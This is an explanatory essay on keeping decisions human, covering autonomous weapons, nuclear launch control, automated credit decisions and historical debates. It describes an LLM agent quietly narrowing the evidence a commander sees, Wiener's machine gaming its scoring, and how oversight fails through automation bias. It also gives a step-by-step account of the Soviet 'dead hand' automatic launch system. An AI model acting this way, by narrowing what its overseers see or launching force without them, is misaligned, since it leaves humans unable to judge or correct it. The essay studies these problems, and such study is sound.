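# Which decisions must stay human, and how the answer shapes policy on autonomous weapons and other automated decisions

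## What it means to reserve a decision for people

A reserved decision is one that a person must make under some rule or principle. Many people would reserve decisions to kill in war, launch a nuclear weapon or sentence a defendant, and some would add refusing a loan or rejecting a job applicant. Software can now do or prepare much of this work, so governments, courts and armies have to settle which parts must stay with people. States have argued about autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the 1980 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). In November 2026 they gave themselves two more years to draft an instrument and left open whether it would be binding, according to the Turkish news outlet Anews (*UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation*, 2026).

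The arguments are hard to follow partly because "a human must decide" has several meanings, and people who agree with the phrase often disagree about what it requires.

### Four meanings of "a human must decide"

Reserving a decision for people can mean that a person makes the choice, so that the act happens because someone picked it over an alternative. It can mean that a person exercises judgement by weighing the reasons for and against in the particular case. It can mean that a person controls the execution and can steer or stop it. Or it can mean that a person answers for the result, and so has to explain it and take the blame or pay. One careful person who handles a matter from start to finish does all four, but machines make it easy to separate them.

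Reserving a decision for people can mean that a person makes the choice, judges the case, can stop the action, or answers for the result, and a person can have any one of these roles without the other three. Four versions of a missile strike on a truck show this. In the first, a lieutenant has forty targets on her screen and a few seconds for each. She approves the truck and rejects the car behind it, but she weighs nothing, nobody can recall the missile, and army rules blame her colonel for mistakes. In the second, a military lawyer studies the drone footage for an hour and concludes that the truck is a lawful target. His only role is to judge, because a program treats his opinion as one of thirty inputs and fires based on its own score. In the third, an operator follows the weapon as a dot on a map and can abort the strike, but she did not pick the truck, cannot see what it carries, and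 would face no inquiry over the hit. In the fourth, a major takes command of the unit when the weapon is already in the air and out of contact. His army's rules make him answerable for everything the unit does, including this strike, though he neither chose nor judged the target and could not have called the weapon back.

A bank that refuses a nurse a car loan can divide the decision among its staff in the same way. The clerk who clicked "refuse" could have clicked "accept", but he never opened her file, the refusal letter went out immediately, and only the bank is liable. An analyst may have read every page and concluded that she would repay, but his note had almost no effect on the result of the scoring model that decides applications. A supervisor may be able to hold the evening's letters, but she sees only a batch number. The director who must justify the refusal to the regulator may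 never have heard of the nurse.

If a rule requires only "a human decision", the army or the bank can supply whichever of the four is easiest to provide. Actual proposals vary just as much. In *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?*, the philosopher Jovana Davidovic (2026) reviews calls for human involvement in the kill chain, the series of steps from finding a target to striking it. Some people want human control, some want judgement or deliberation, and others ask only that the system preserve the commander's intent. She observes that nearly everyone agrees that people should stay in the process, even where it is unclear what they have agreed to.

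In September 2026, the CCW's Group of Governmental Experts (GGE), which discusses autonomous weapons in Geneva, adopted a report that calls for "control and human judgment". Hours earlier, according to a UN transcript, Türkiye's delegate had said that these words do not require constant direct control at every phase of a weapon's use. In March, the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots had told the group in its *Statement on Box V* (2026) that meaningful responsibility is possible only with meaningful human control, which is roughly the idea that people need more than nominal control over individual attacks. As a claim about rules, this is false, because an army can make an officer answer for a weapon he never controlled. The coalition must mean that blaming him would be unfair or empty. Philosophers call the result a responsibility gap, a harm for which nobody can fairly be blamed because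 a machine chose the act.

### The loop, the autonomous weapon and the decision-support system

Engineers and soldiers usually describe the human role in terms of a loop. A person in the loop must approve each action before it happens. A person on the loop can watch the machine and stop it, and a person out of the loop does neither. The lieutenant is in the loop, the operator with the abort key is on it, and the major is out of it. The terms describe a person's position in the process, so they capture choice and control fairly well, but not judgement. The lieutenant, who has a few seconds per target, is as much in the loop as an officer who studies one target all morning.

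An autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, identifies, selects and engages (applies force to) targets without further human intervention. UN texts use the term "lethal autonomous weapon system", or LAWS. A remotely operated drone is different because its human operator may make every decision about targets and force, as Anews explains in *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026).

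In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), a humanitarian organisation that promotes the law of armed conflict, describes how an autonomous weapon works. After a person switches the weapon on, its sensors measure such things as heat, shape or speed. It fires when the readings match a stored "target profile", such as the radar signature of a type of military vehicle. The user therefore cannot know in advance exactly what it will hit, or when and where. This does not require artificial intelligence. Landmines work this way, and so do some modes of the close-in guns that shoot down incoming missiles. Mines leave people out of the loop, but the ICRC says almost all other autonomous weapons now in use have an operator on the loop, who watches in real time and can intervene. The definition excludes weapons that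 only navigate by themselves or lock on to a target that a person has already picked.

Writing a target profile does not count as selecting a target. The GGE's *Rolling Text* (2025), a working draft from December, treats a system as autonomous even if a human operator sets the target parameters. In September 2026, according to the UN transcript, the group's chair added that the definition depends on what a system can do, regardless of its designers' purpose. He said a system still meets the definition if personnel name a class of targets and the system determines which objects in that class to strike. He contrasted this with a case in which personnel have themselves identified a particular formation.

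A decision-support system recommends or ranks options, while a person formally decides. The Lieber Institute's *Target Selection by Machines* distinguishes these systems from autonomous weapons by who selects the target. An autonomous weapon can select a target without a human, whereas a support tool informs a human who selects it. Human judgement can be lost with either kind of system.

In an example from Davidovic, a commander tells a software agent that one of several trucks may hold a hostage and asks it to find out which. The agent is built on a large language model, so it can take orders in plain speech and plan its own steps. It compares the sensor feeds, finds that three cameras recorded a patch of blue matching the hostage's clothing, and returns a probable answer. A person still decides what to do about the truck, but the agent has decided which sensors to trust, how to interpret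 conflicts between them, and when it had enough evidence to stop looking. Davidovic argues that such steps often determine why a force hits one target and spares another. She sets a modest minimum condition, that human judgement must be a key part of both the explanation and the justification of what happened, and she thinks such agents fail it.

Davidovic considers the objection that a human receives the evidence and makes the final decision. The value of this human review depends on what the person can check. An officer who sees only the agent's summary cannot weigh the evidence the agent discarded, and automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, makes a thorough review even less likely. The example is partly a forecast, though, because she knows of no public evidence that Lattice, the battle-management platform of the American company Anduril, has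 such an agent at its centre.

### What the law of war demands of an attacker

Three rules of international humanitarian law (IHL), the law of armed conflict, come up in almost every dispute about autonomous weapons.

Distinction means that attackers may aim only at combatants and military objectives. They may not aim at civilians who are not taking a direct part in the fighting, or at soldiers who are surrendering or too badly hurt to fight. This judgement can be difficult, because a soldier lowering his rifle to surrender may look much the same to a sensor as one about to shoulder it, and states disagree on whether a white flag signals surrender or a wish to talk.

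Proportionality forbids an attack if the attacker expects civilian harm that would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage. Someone has to compare, for example, the value of destroying a radar with four likely deaths in a house next to it, and that value is higher just before an air offensive than a week after it.

Precautions in attack are the steps planners and commanders must take, as far as feasible, to check the target and spare civilians. A commander who learns that the market beside an arms depot empties at dusk has to judge whether the attack can wait until then.

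Autonomous weapons change when people can make these judgements. The ICRC reasons that because nobody intervenes after activation, the user must assess, when activating the weapon, every strike it might carry out across the whole area and period in which it is active. A civilian vehicle that an army has requisitioned to take soldiers to the front is a lawful target only while it is used that way. If someone activates a weapon in the morning with that type of vehicle in its target profile, it may encounter the vehicle in the afternoon with a family inside. The ICRC would therefore limit autonomous weapons to targets such as tanks, military radars and warships, whose military character hardly changes from hour to hour.

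This reasoning contains two arguments. The first is that a generalised profile cannot capture the many ways in which a person shows that he has stopped fighting, or an object returns to civilian use. The second is that the duties belong to people. The treaty text addresses "those who plan or decide upon an attack", and the ICRC insists that they cannot leave a machine process to determine whether an attack is lawful. Better sensors and software would weaken the first argument but not the second.

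### Four grounds and a test

Arguments for reserving a decision for people, in war or in civilian life, usually rest on one of four grounds. The most common is that machines decide less well. For example, a weapon might fail to recognise a surrender, or a credit model might misjudge someone with an irregular income. The second is that someone must answer for the outcome. The third is that the affected person is owed a human decision, because letting a machine decide someone's life or prospects offends human dignity, however accurate the machine is. The fourth is that only people have the authority to decide. A program cannot hold the office that gives a judge the power to sentence, and Stop Killer Robots similarly holds that chains of command "will and must always be human". Davidovic gives a similar list of the purposes behind calls for human judgement: safety, responsibility, dignity and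 institutional stability.

These grounds support two kinds of claim. A performance claim is that the decision should stay human because machines make it worse, so it no longer applies once machines improve enough. An in-principle claim is that the decision should stay human even if a machine would make it better. The two can be told apart by asking whether the claim would still hold if a machine made fewer errors at the task than the people who do it now.

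If the reason to reserve a decision for people is that machines decide less well, that reason no longer applies once machines improve. Arguments from dignity and authority still apply, since a low error rate does not make a program a military officer or a judge. The argument from answerability may or may not, depending on why people want someone to answer for the decision. Some want a person to blame because the fear of blame makes people careful, and a machine that makes fewer mistakes already achieves what they wanted. Others think that the family of a man killed by mistake is owed someone who must account for it, and that making fewer mistakes does nothing for the families still affected.

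The test's weak spot is the word "errors". Whether a soldier was surrendering is a question of fact, and a tribunal with good footage could decide whether the machine got it right. There is no comparable way to check a judgment about how many civilian deaths would be justified to destroy one radar. The ICRC says that even sorting people and objects into lawful and unlawful targets involves value judgments that resist being fully reduced to a formula. Someone who takes this view can refuse to suppose that the machine makes fewer errors, because "fewer errors" has no clear meaning for such a decision. That is a stronger position than doubting today's technology, and a speaker who says that machines "cannot" judge proportionality may mean either.

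### From grounds to policies

People who make a performance claim tend to favour a testing standard that lets an army or a bank use a machine once it has passed. People who make an in-principle claim tend to favour a ban or a required human role. Those who expect machines to do at least as well as people, and see no objection in principle, usually want no special rule. Russia took a similar position at a preparatory meeting in September 2026, according to the UN's transcript for the *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. It argued that autonomous weapons could do less harm and said it saw no convincing case for new restrictions.

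These tendencies have important exceptions. In its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the ICRC calls for a ban on autonomous weapons that target people, largely because of the risk. It finds it difficult to imagine a realistic combat situation in which such a weapon would not pose a significant danger of unlawful killing. That is a claim about performance, so on its face it supports "not yet" rather than "never". The ICRC gets from there to a ban by arguing, in its longer paper, that bans work best before a weapon spreads, as with blinding lasers.

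Another argument in the working paper, that armed groups and criminals may get hold of these weapons, fits neither label neatly. Making the weapons more accurate would not remove this worry, which depends on smuggling and export control rather than on who ought to decide. For autonomous weapons that attack objects, the ICRC supports requiring human judgement and control, together with testing in realistic conditions. The ICRC therefore asks for three of the four policies, depending on the target.

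Agreement on the human role does not settle the policy either. According to the UN transcript of the same September meeting, Russia called human control an important element in compliance with the law, and Austria said that humans must always remain in control. Russia would leave the forms and methods of control to each state. Austria wanted a new protocol because it feared that differing national interpretations would undermine the law. They disagree about whether states will restrain themselves without a common rule, and a theory of human judgement cannot resolve that disagreement.

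An in-principle claim can also lead to a rule that requires very little human involvement. If all that matters is that a person with authority takes responsibility for the act, one signature on the morning's orders may be enough, and the weapon can then act without further approval. A bank could meet the same requirement by having a manager sign the scoring policy once a year.

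## Early claims that computers should not make certain decisions, 1960 to 1995

Some of the earliest warnings about leaving decisions to computers came from people who worked on them. In May 1960 the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), published one in the journal *Science*. *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960) rejected the assumption that, because people put everything into a machine, they can always step in and change what it does.

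His evidence was a program that played checkers. It gave numerical weights to factors such as pieces won and freedom of movement. Between games, it reviewed past play and adjusted the weights to fit the games that had ended in wins. After 10 to 20 hours of this, it could beat the man who had programmed it, using tactics he had not foreseen.

Wiener worried mainly about speed. People may not understand why a machine acted until long after it has finished, when their criticism is useless. The power to stop the machine does not help a person who lacks the information to decide when to use it. Wiener compared this person to a patient with locomotor ataxia, whose muscles work but who falls over because he cannot feel where his limbs are. A factory owner who programs his bottle plant for maximum output may be bankrupted by unsaleable stock before he learns that he should have stopped production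 six months earlier. An operator who can abort a missile but cannot see what the target truck carries is in much the same position.

He expected learning machines to take over the button in "push-button war". Nuclear false alarms in later decades made this danger easier to picture. Such a machine could not learn from real nuclear wars, because enough of them to train it would probably have wiped out humanity. It would have to learn from war games, and if the scoring rules differed from what the country wanted, the machine might win on points at the cost of national survival.

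Greater skill does not answer this warning, since a machine that is better at winning on points is more dangerous if the points are wrong. The warning is still a performance claim, because Wiener's objection would go away if the purpose were right and people could follow the machine in time to correct it. He did not name any decision that must stay human. In a later book, *God & Golem, Inc.* (1964), he advised people to "render unto man the things which are man's" and to the computer the things which are the computer's. That advice is sensible, but applying it requires deciding which things belong to each.

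### Weizenbaum's argument

Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, tried to say which decisions computers should not make. He came to the question through his own program, ELIZA, which he described in 1966. It held typed conversations, and its best-known script imitated a psychotherapist who mostly turns the patient's remarks back into questions. *The Limits of Computation* (Berry, 2023) explains that the program scanned each sentence for keywords, ranked them, and applied the rule attached to the highest-ranked one. "Everybody" outranked "I", so a patient who complained about everybody could be asked whom in particular they had in mind. The program understood nothing, yet people confided in it, and Weizenbaum was startled by how quickly they became emotionally involved. The psychiatrist Kenneth Colby, who was working on a similar program, suggested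 that one computer might treat several hundred patients an hour.

In *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), Weizenbaum explains why he thought this wrong, starting with a distinction between deciding and choosing. A computer decides when it reaches a branch in its program and follows the path its rules specify. He used the example of Terry Winograd's program, which moved simulated blocks and could answer questions about what it had done. If a user keeps asking why it moved a block, each answer gives an earlier step, until the last gives the user's own command. A person's reasons can instead end in "Because I chose to". Weizenbaum thought that many people at work only decide in this sense, so putting a person in the process does not guarantee a choice. The bank clerk who clicks "refuse" on an unopened file could be one of them.

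This distinction concerns who is responsible for an act, and it gives no reason to expect computers to make worse decisions. Weizenbaum even allowed that every human act may involve a chain of calculations. He needed a second argument, about experience, to conclude that computers should not replace judges and therapists.

He set no limit on how intelligent a computer might become, but he denied that it could acquire its intelligence as people do. A person learns what grief or shame is by having a body and growing up among other people. A computer's "socialization", his word for what it learns from its dealings with the world, must be different, so its intelligence must remain alien to ours in some human affairs. He argued that the same is true between human cultures, where even a clever outsider cannot responsibly settle some matters in a society he does not understand. The outsider can always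 reach a decision, if only by flipping a coin, but he would reach it on the wrong basis.

The comparison with the outsider explains a passage by Weizenbaum that otherwise looks like mere abuse, which Berry (2024) quotes at length in *Judging Computation*. Weizenbaum grants that computers can make judicial decisions and psychiatric judgements, and says that they can flip coins in more sophisticated ways than any patient human being. He allows that some of their answers may be right, but holds that they would inevitably rest on grounds that "no human being should be willing to accept". He concludes that computers ought not to be given such tasks, and that this is an ethical question that no technical advance can settle.

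Read this way, Weizenbaum makes an in-principle claim. A few lines later, though, he argues that because nobody can "now" make a computer wise, computers should not at present be given work that requires wisdom. That is a claim about performance, and it would no longer hold if somebody built a wise computer. He may have thought nobody ever would, in which case "now" is only caution. But a reader who accepts this weaker claim does not yet have a reason to accept the stronger one. The historian Philipp Sarasin (2022), rereading the whole book decades later, also found it sweeping and contradictory.

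The comparison with a coin is not enough to support the stronger claim. A coin toss has no connection with the facts of a case, whereas a program can weigh a defendant's record and circumstances even if it has never felt shame. Human judges also regularly sentence people whose lives they have not shared. If a lack of common experience always disqualified a judge, many human judges would be disqualified too. If it disqualifies a judge only when the gap is wide enough to impair judgement, the claim becomes one about performance, and someone has to find out how wide a gap that is.

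The remaining argument is that a defendant is owed acceptable reasons as well as an acceptable sentence. Buchanan (1976), in *Review of Joseph Weizenbaum’s Computer Power and Human Reason*, offered a partial answer. He argued that a program becomes less dangerous if it can show its line of reasoning from problem to solution and people can question its assumptions. A defendant's lawyer could then challenge the reasons the program gave. Weizenbaum, given what he meant by choosing, would have denied that those reasons were the program's own.

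Buchanan, a computer scientist at Stanford, also restated the main theme of Weizenbaum's book as a short argument: it is wrong to cause people to be treated as less than whole persons; computers can never fully understand human problems, because parts of human experience cannot be put into a language; so it is wrong to have computers deal with human affairs that call for understanding and empathy. His best objection is to the first premise, since it is sometimes desirable to treat people as anonymous, as in voting. A ballot counter would do the job worse by considering each voter as a whole person. Weizenbaum therefore needs another premise to specify which decisions require treating people as whole persons. Saying that they are the ones that call for empathy comes close to assuming the answer.

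### McCarthy's reply

John McCarthy coined the term "artificial intelligence" and ran Stanford's laboratory for it. Joseph Weizenbaum's *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976) cites him as asking what judges know that we cannot tell a computer, and calls the very asking of such a question a "monstrous obscenity". In his review, *An Unreasonable Book* (1976), McCarthy stood by the question but changed "tell" to "eventually tell", and said it applied especially to anything one human can reliably teach another.

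McCarthy agreed with Weizenbaum that computers should not do what nobody should do. Weizenbaum later offered this principle as a minimal moral imperative for computer scientists (Fuchs-Kittowski, 2023). It forbids the same acts to people and computers, so it reserves nothing for people. The two disagreed about whether there is work that people should do and computers should not. McCarthy saw that Weizenbaum's objection to computer therapy went beyond a belief that computers would do it badly, and he compared it to the old religious objections to dissecting human bodies. He also thought the book's vehement, vague moralising was dangerous because anyone who claimed the authority to apply it could abuse it.

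Weizenbaum answered in April 1976 in *A Response to John McCarthy*. His example was prefrontal lobotomy, brain surgery that "cures" certain mental disorders but does terrible harm to the patient. He feared that computer therapy would lead patients to regard themselves as mere objects, and would spread an image of what it is to be human that would do too much damage to human culture. He accepted some detachment, since a surgeon has to see the patient as something to cut while operating, but he thought the surgeon should still keep some sense of the patient as a whole person.

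McCarthy (1976) responded two days later in *Reply to Weizenbaum's Reply and Challenge to a Debate*. He countered the argument from experience by citing people who are deaf, mute and blind, yet develop views of the world surprisingly like everyone else's. He preferred to say that lobotomy does not cure people, because it destroys essential parts of their personalities. His proposed questions for a public debate included whether it is immoral to try to write a program that gives psychiatric treatment, assuming the precautions customary in medicine for testing efficacy and side effects. He had no such program to recommend, and thought work on one was premature until people understood mental processes better. He also asked how a poor graduate student in artificial intelligence could be sure of not committing an obscenity.

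McCarthy's example of deaf-blind people shows that someone can come to understand people without sight or hearing. But it proves less than he wanted, because a deaf-blind child still has a human body and usually a family, which Weizenbaum said a computer lacks. To refute Weizenbaum, McCarthy needed a case of understanding without a human upbringing, and no such case existed in 1976.

His point about "cure" is much better. If harm to a patient's personality counts as part of the result, a treatment that causes it has failed, and nobody needs a separate moral rule to reject it. Weizenbaum's fear that patients would come to see themselves as objects is a prediction about side effects, and a trial could look for them. His fear for human culture is also a claim about consequences, but it is harder to test. A trial compares treated patients with untreated ones, and if the whole society changes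 its idea of what a person is, both groups change together. ELIZA was evidence that people become attached to such programs, but not that the attachment harms them.

McCarthy's position amounts to a testing standard, which is the policy that fits a claim about performance. This standard works well for therapy, where patients can report whether they feel better and doctors can follow them for years. It works less well for his own example of the judge, because people disagree about what a test of sentencing should measure, and a judge who follows the law may have to pass a sentence that does the defendant no good.

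### Moor and the question of competence

In *Are There Decisions Computers Should Never Make?* (1979), the philosopher James Moor accepted that computers can make decisions in a useful sense, and he treated their competence as an empirical matter. People can judge it as they judge a human expert's, by the record of past decisions and the justification offered for them. On this view, nobody can know in advance that a computer will never be fit to diagnose an illness or sentence a burglar, but a computer that is unfit today should not do the work today.

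Moor's one exception was that people should choose their own basic goals and values, and set the priorities among them. He thought computers could be left to decide how to reach those goals where they prove competent.

This exception would hold even if machines made fewer errors. Nobody could show that a computer chose better values than people do without first choosing a standard for better values, which is the decision in question. Wiener's war machine went wrong here, because a perfect record at the game could not show whether the game was worth winning.

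It is much less clear how far Moor's exception for setting priorities among basic values reaches. Suppose a court has to sentence a nineteen-year-old burglar who has just begun an apprenticeship. A year in prison would protect his neighbours for that year, but it would probably end the apprenticeship. A legislature can declare that sentences should both protect the public and reform offenders, but it seldom says how much of one to give up for the other, so whoever passes the sentence has to decide. If that decision counts as setting priorities among basic values, Moor has reserved a large part of sentencing for people. If it does not, somebody must decide the trade-off in advance and write it into the program, and that person will in effect be sentencing thousands of offenders whose cases he never sees.

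Moor's method also has a practical gap. A record can show that a program reads X-rays well, because hospitals take many X-rays and find out later who was ill. No such record exists for the decision to launch a nuclear weapon in response to a warning, and there may never be one. Moor can reply that nobody should then trust the machine, which seems right, but this may reserve the decision for humans forever without any principle that requires it.

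### The first laws

Legislators, by contrast, took up the problem because of public anger about files. In 1974 the newspaper *Le Monde* revealed SAFARI, a French government project to link records on citizens through a single identification number. The government appointed a commission, whose work led to the law of 6 January 1978 on computing, files and freedoms.

Under Article 2 of that law, no court decision involving an assessment of human behaviour could be based ("pour fondement") on automatic processing that defined the person's profile or personality. For decisions by public authorities and private bodies, the law prohibited such processing only as the *sole* basis ("pour seul fondement"). A bank could therefore use a personality score along with other evidence, but a judge, on the plain wording, could not base a decision on one even after reading the whole file. The rule for courts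 restricted what a human judge could rely on, which went further than requiring a human decision.

Both rules covered only assessments of behaviour that used a profile. A pension office could still let a computer work out a payment from years of service, and a court could let one calculate the interest on a debt. Article 3 also gave people the right to know and contest the information and reasoning used in automatic processing when its results were invoked against them. This addressed a complaint Weizenbaum had made in 1972, quoted by Berry, that when nobody is responsible for "what the machine says", nobody has any basis for challenging it.

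Article 2 made no exception for accurate profiles, so better software would not have lifted the ban. This wording is consistent with an objection in principle to using profiles, but a legislator who only distrusted the profiles of 1978, and did not want every court to argue about their accuracy, might have written the same words.

The European Union's data protection directive of 1995, Directive 95/46, extended a version of the idea to all member states. Article 15 gave people the right not to be subject to a decision that had legal effects on them or significantly affected them, if it was "based solely on automated processing" of data intended to evaluate personal aspects such as performance at work, creditworthiness, reliability and conduct. The rule would have applied to a bank that let a scoring program refuse a nurse a car loan without anyone looking at her application. The European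 Commission explained in 1992 that a cash machine refusing a customer money because she had reached her credit limit would not be covered, since the machine draws up no profile of her.

The directive allowed large exceptions. A fully automatic decision was lawful in connection with a contract if the person got what he had asked for, or if suitable safeguards protected his interests, such as a chance to give his point of view. A national law could also authorise automatic decisions if it included safeguards. The nurse's bank might therefore keep its program if it gave her a chance to respond.

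The Commission gave two different kinds of reason for the rule while drafting it. Its 1990 proposal said that people have an interest in taking part in decisions that matter to them, and that institutions would deny them this by judging them only by their "data shadow". More accurate data would not let them take part. In 1992 the Commission added that a computer's output looks objective, so a human decision-maker may give it too much weight and abdicate responsibility. The rule does little to address this problem, known as automation bias, because it covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing. A decision might fall outside it merely because an official signs the letter, even if he always accepts the computer's score. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation, which replaced the directive in 2018, kept the word "solely".

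Article 15 also did not apply to defence, state security or the state's activities in criminal law, because the whole directive excluded them. In 1995, European law therefore gave people some protection when a computer refused them a loan, but that protection did not cover computers that chose targets or helped to sentence people.

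## Human control of nuclear launch, 1979 to 2026

More governments support human control of nuclear launch than of any other decision in this field. Even the United States and China have promised it. Supporters usually begin their case with the Cold War, when warning computers several times reported missile attacks that were not happening.

### The false alarms

On 9 November 1979, screens at the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), the joint American and Canadian warning centre, showed 1,400 Soviet missiles on their way. The same picture reached the Pentagon and the headquarters that controlled American bombers and land-based missiles. According to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), software that simulated a Soviet attack for tests had got into the live display. The press heard that someone had loaded the wrong tape, but NORAD's commander later admitted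 that nobody could reproduce the failure.

In response to what people saw on the screens, ten fighters took off, as did the president's airborne command post, without the president aboard. The Union of Concerned Scientists reports that missile crews went on their highest alert and bomber crews boarded their aircraft. At the six-minute mark, it says, leaders decided against retaliation because satellite data showed no missiles. In the National Security Archive's less reassuring account, NORAD concluded eight minutes after the missiles appeared on the screens that an "attack was underway".

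In June 1980, NORAD's computers were sending out routine messages in which the number of missiles launched normally read 000. Some of the zeros changed to 2s, which the Pentagon blamed on a faulty 46-cent chip, and headquarters received reports of 2 and then 200 missiles launched from submarines. Bomber crews started their engines. The satellites and radars showed nothing unusual, and commanders called off the alert. The same thing happened three days later, while NORAD was running its computers to find the fault.

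During one of these alarms, an aide woke Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Carter's national security adviser, at three in the morning to report that 250 missiles had been launched, then called back to say it was 2,200. According to Robert Gates, who had worked on Brzezinski's staff, the president would have had three to seven minutes to order retaliation, and Brzezinski was a minute from calling him when he learned in a third call that other warning systems had detected no launches. Gates dated the incident to November 1979, while Kimball (2019) dates it to June 1980.

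Harold Brown, the defence secretary, told Carter to expect more false alarms and concluded that the country had to keep "our confidence in the human element" of the warning system. That is a fair reading, but in 1979 and 1980 the officers checked one set of machines against another. A program could also withhold an alarm until the satellites and radars agreed. These episodes are therefore evidence for independent sensors at least as much as for human judgement.

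According to the Archive's summary, the political scientist Scott Sagan doubted that the safeguards were as good as Brown believed. He argued that if the Soviet Union had been testing missiles at the same moment, or if relations had been worse that week, officers might have launched the bombers or done something worse. Reporters asked whether Soviet duty officers might see the American alert and start their own. A defence official replied that he hoped Soviet safeguards were as good as the American ones.

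The best-known false alarm occurred in the Soviet Union on 26 September 1983, when Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty at the centre near Moscow that received data from early-warning satellites. Russia Matters' *Nuclear Near Miss* (2018) recounts that a satellite reported one missile launched from Montana and then four more. The system passed the alerts to the General Staff automatically, and Petrov had about ten minutes to say whether they were real. He judged them false because five missiles were too few for the massive American attack he had been briefed to expect, and ground radars had detected nothing. The satellite had mistaken sunlight reflected from cloud tops for missile launches.

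Petrov knew the system unusually well because most of his work was tuning its software, which the Soviet Union had put into service the year before, although it was not fully ready. An officer who had only seen the screen would have had less reason to doubt the system.

Pavel Podvig, who runs the research project Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces (2022), cautions that the popular story that Petrov averted a nuclear war may not be quite correct. He points out that Petrov sat several layers down the chain of command, and he believes nobody would have launched on that information. If he is right, the protection came from several people in sequence, each of whom would have wanted more evidence. One person at the end of an otherwise automatic process would provide much less protection.

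### Perimeter and the people in the bunker

Petrov's first reason relied on a risky assumption, because an enemy might open with a few missiles aimed at the leadership. Soviet planners feared such a strike, and in the 1970s they designed a system, known as Perimeter or the "dead hand", to retaliate if it succeeded. The nuclear analyst Bruce Blair interviewed Russians who had designed and operated the system, and described the following steps in *Russia's Doomsday Weapons* (1993).

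1. In a crisis, the General Staff sends a message to a special radio station. The message contains part of the codes that unlock the missiles, and it enables the station to act on its own.
2. Devices at the station register whether contact with the General Staff has broken off and whether nuclear weapons have exploded nearby.
3. If both have happened, the apparatus puts together a launch order and transmits it through a buried antenna to sites as far as 600 miles away.
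4. Rockets at those sites fire themselves across the missile fields. During a flight of about half an hour, they broadcast the order directly to the nuclear missiles, which launch without any action by their local crews.

In November 1984, American intelligence tracked an exercise of the system. A communications rocket relayed an order to a missile in Kazakhstan, and the missile flew to Kamchatka.

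Accounts differ on the role of the people at the station. In Blair's account, a small team carried out "certain mechanical procedures" and everything else was automatic. David Hoffman, who wrote a history of the system, told ABC News in *Russia's 'Doomsday Machine' Still Ready for Action?* that the officers were a "human firewall" with criteria to apply. He added that people disagree about whether the officers would have deliberated or released the rockets as they had been drilled to. Both accounts put a person in the loop, but if Blair is right, the only real choice came earlier, when the General Staff switched the system on without knowing what would follow. Someone who activates an autonomous weapon also has to choose without knowing what will follow.

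Hoffman also said that the purpose was to take pressure off ageing leaders. A leader who trusts that retaliation will follow even if he dies can wait to see whether a warning is real. Automating the second strike may therefore have made a launch on a false alarm less likely. Blair was more worried about an accidental launch, a danger he thought clearly rose in a crisis.

The United States dealt with the same fear by keeping the launch decision human but giving authority to people besides the president. According to Blair, from the 1950s until at least the mid-1980s, some American commanders could order nuclear retaliation themselves if they lost contact with the national leadership and saw signs of nuclear explosions on American soil.

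### The promises of 2022 to 2025

Governments made the recent promises in response to artificial intelligence, and the differences in wording matter. In 2022 the United States, Britain and France issued a joint statement on human control. The UN General Assembly's *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025) quotes the British and French policy of keeping "human control and involvement" in every action "critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions". The Assembly did not attribute those words to the United States, but the omission alone does not show that Washington had abandoned them.

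On 16 November 2024, the United States and China, under Presidents Biden and Xi, affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Their statement covers only the decision, while the British and French wording also covers the information that leaders receive and the carrying out of their orders.

The US Congress followed in December 2024 with section 1638 of the defence act for fiscal 2025, under which the use of AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards. The Center for AI Policy's *FY 2025's NDAA Is a Valuable Yet Incomplete Accomplishment* quotes one of these safeguards, the principle of "requiring positive human actions in execution of decisions by the President". Read literally, this principle protects the steps that follow the president's decision and presupposes that a president makes that decision. The Emerging Technology Observatory lists the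 section as enacted law under the heading "Sense of Congress", a label legislators normally use to state a view without creating a duty that a court could enforce.

On 1 December 2025 the UN General Assembly went further than any of these by demanding human control and oversight of nuclear command, control and communications systems as a whole. It also urged nuclear-armed states to publish policies under which such systems "will not autonomously initiate decisions on the use of nuclear weapons". According to the voting record, 118 states voted in favour, 9 voted against and 44 abstained.

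Every nuclear-weapon state opposed the resolution or abstained, according to *Global Governance of the AI–Nuclear Nexus* (Mennesson and Harjani, 2026). *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* (Klare, 2025) reports that the United States and Russia had both voted no in committee a month earlier. The American delegation said a companion resolution on military AI risked leading to "a global governance regime" with central control over a critical technology. That is an objection to outside supervision, and a government can hold it while fully intending to keep a person in charge of its own missiles.

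These texts put little legal pressure on states. General Assembly resolutions of this kind are not binding, and the 2024 affirmation was a political statement by two presidents, one of whom has since left office. The American vote in 2025 showed that the Trump administration would not endorse a broader rule, but it did not repeal section 1638 or retract the affirmation. Russia's position is less clear, because the resolution cites declarations by China, the United States, France and Britain but none by Russia.

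### What a human order leaves to machines

Before a president orders a launch, sensors must detect a possible attack, a person or machine must assess whether it is real, and advisers must set out the options. Crews must then carry out the order. A government could automate every step before the order and still keep a promise of human control over "the decision to use nuclear weapons".

Section 1638 seems to permit much of this. Encode, an advocacy group that helped develop the provision, explains in *U.S. Sets Historic AI Policy for Nuclear Weapons in FY2025 NDAA* that the policy allows AI in early warning and strategic communications while people keep the decision to use nuclear weapons.

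Suppose that in 1979 a program had combined the satellite, radar and computer data into one line on the screen, "attack, 97 per cent certain". If the program had given too much weight to the faulty feed, nobody at NORAD could have noticed that the satellites disagreed, because the screen would have shown only the combined percentage. The president would then have had perhaps five minutes to accept or reject that number. He would have been in the loop and made the choice, but with almost nothing to base it on. Automation bias would have added to the problem.

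The British and French wording offers more protection because it covers "informing" as well as deciding. But it applies only to "critical" actions, and each government decides which actions are critical. "Involvement" is also vague, since an analyst who watches the program's output without access to the raw data is arguably involved.

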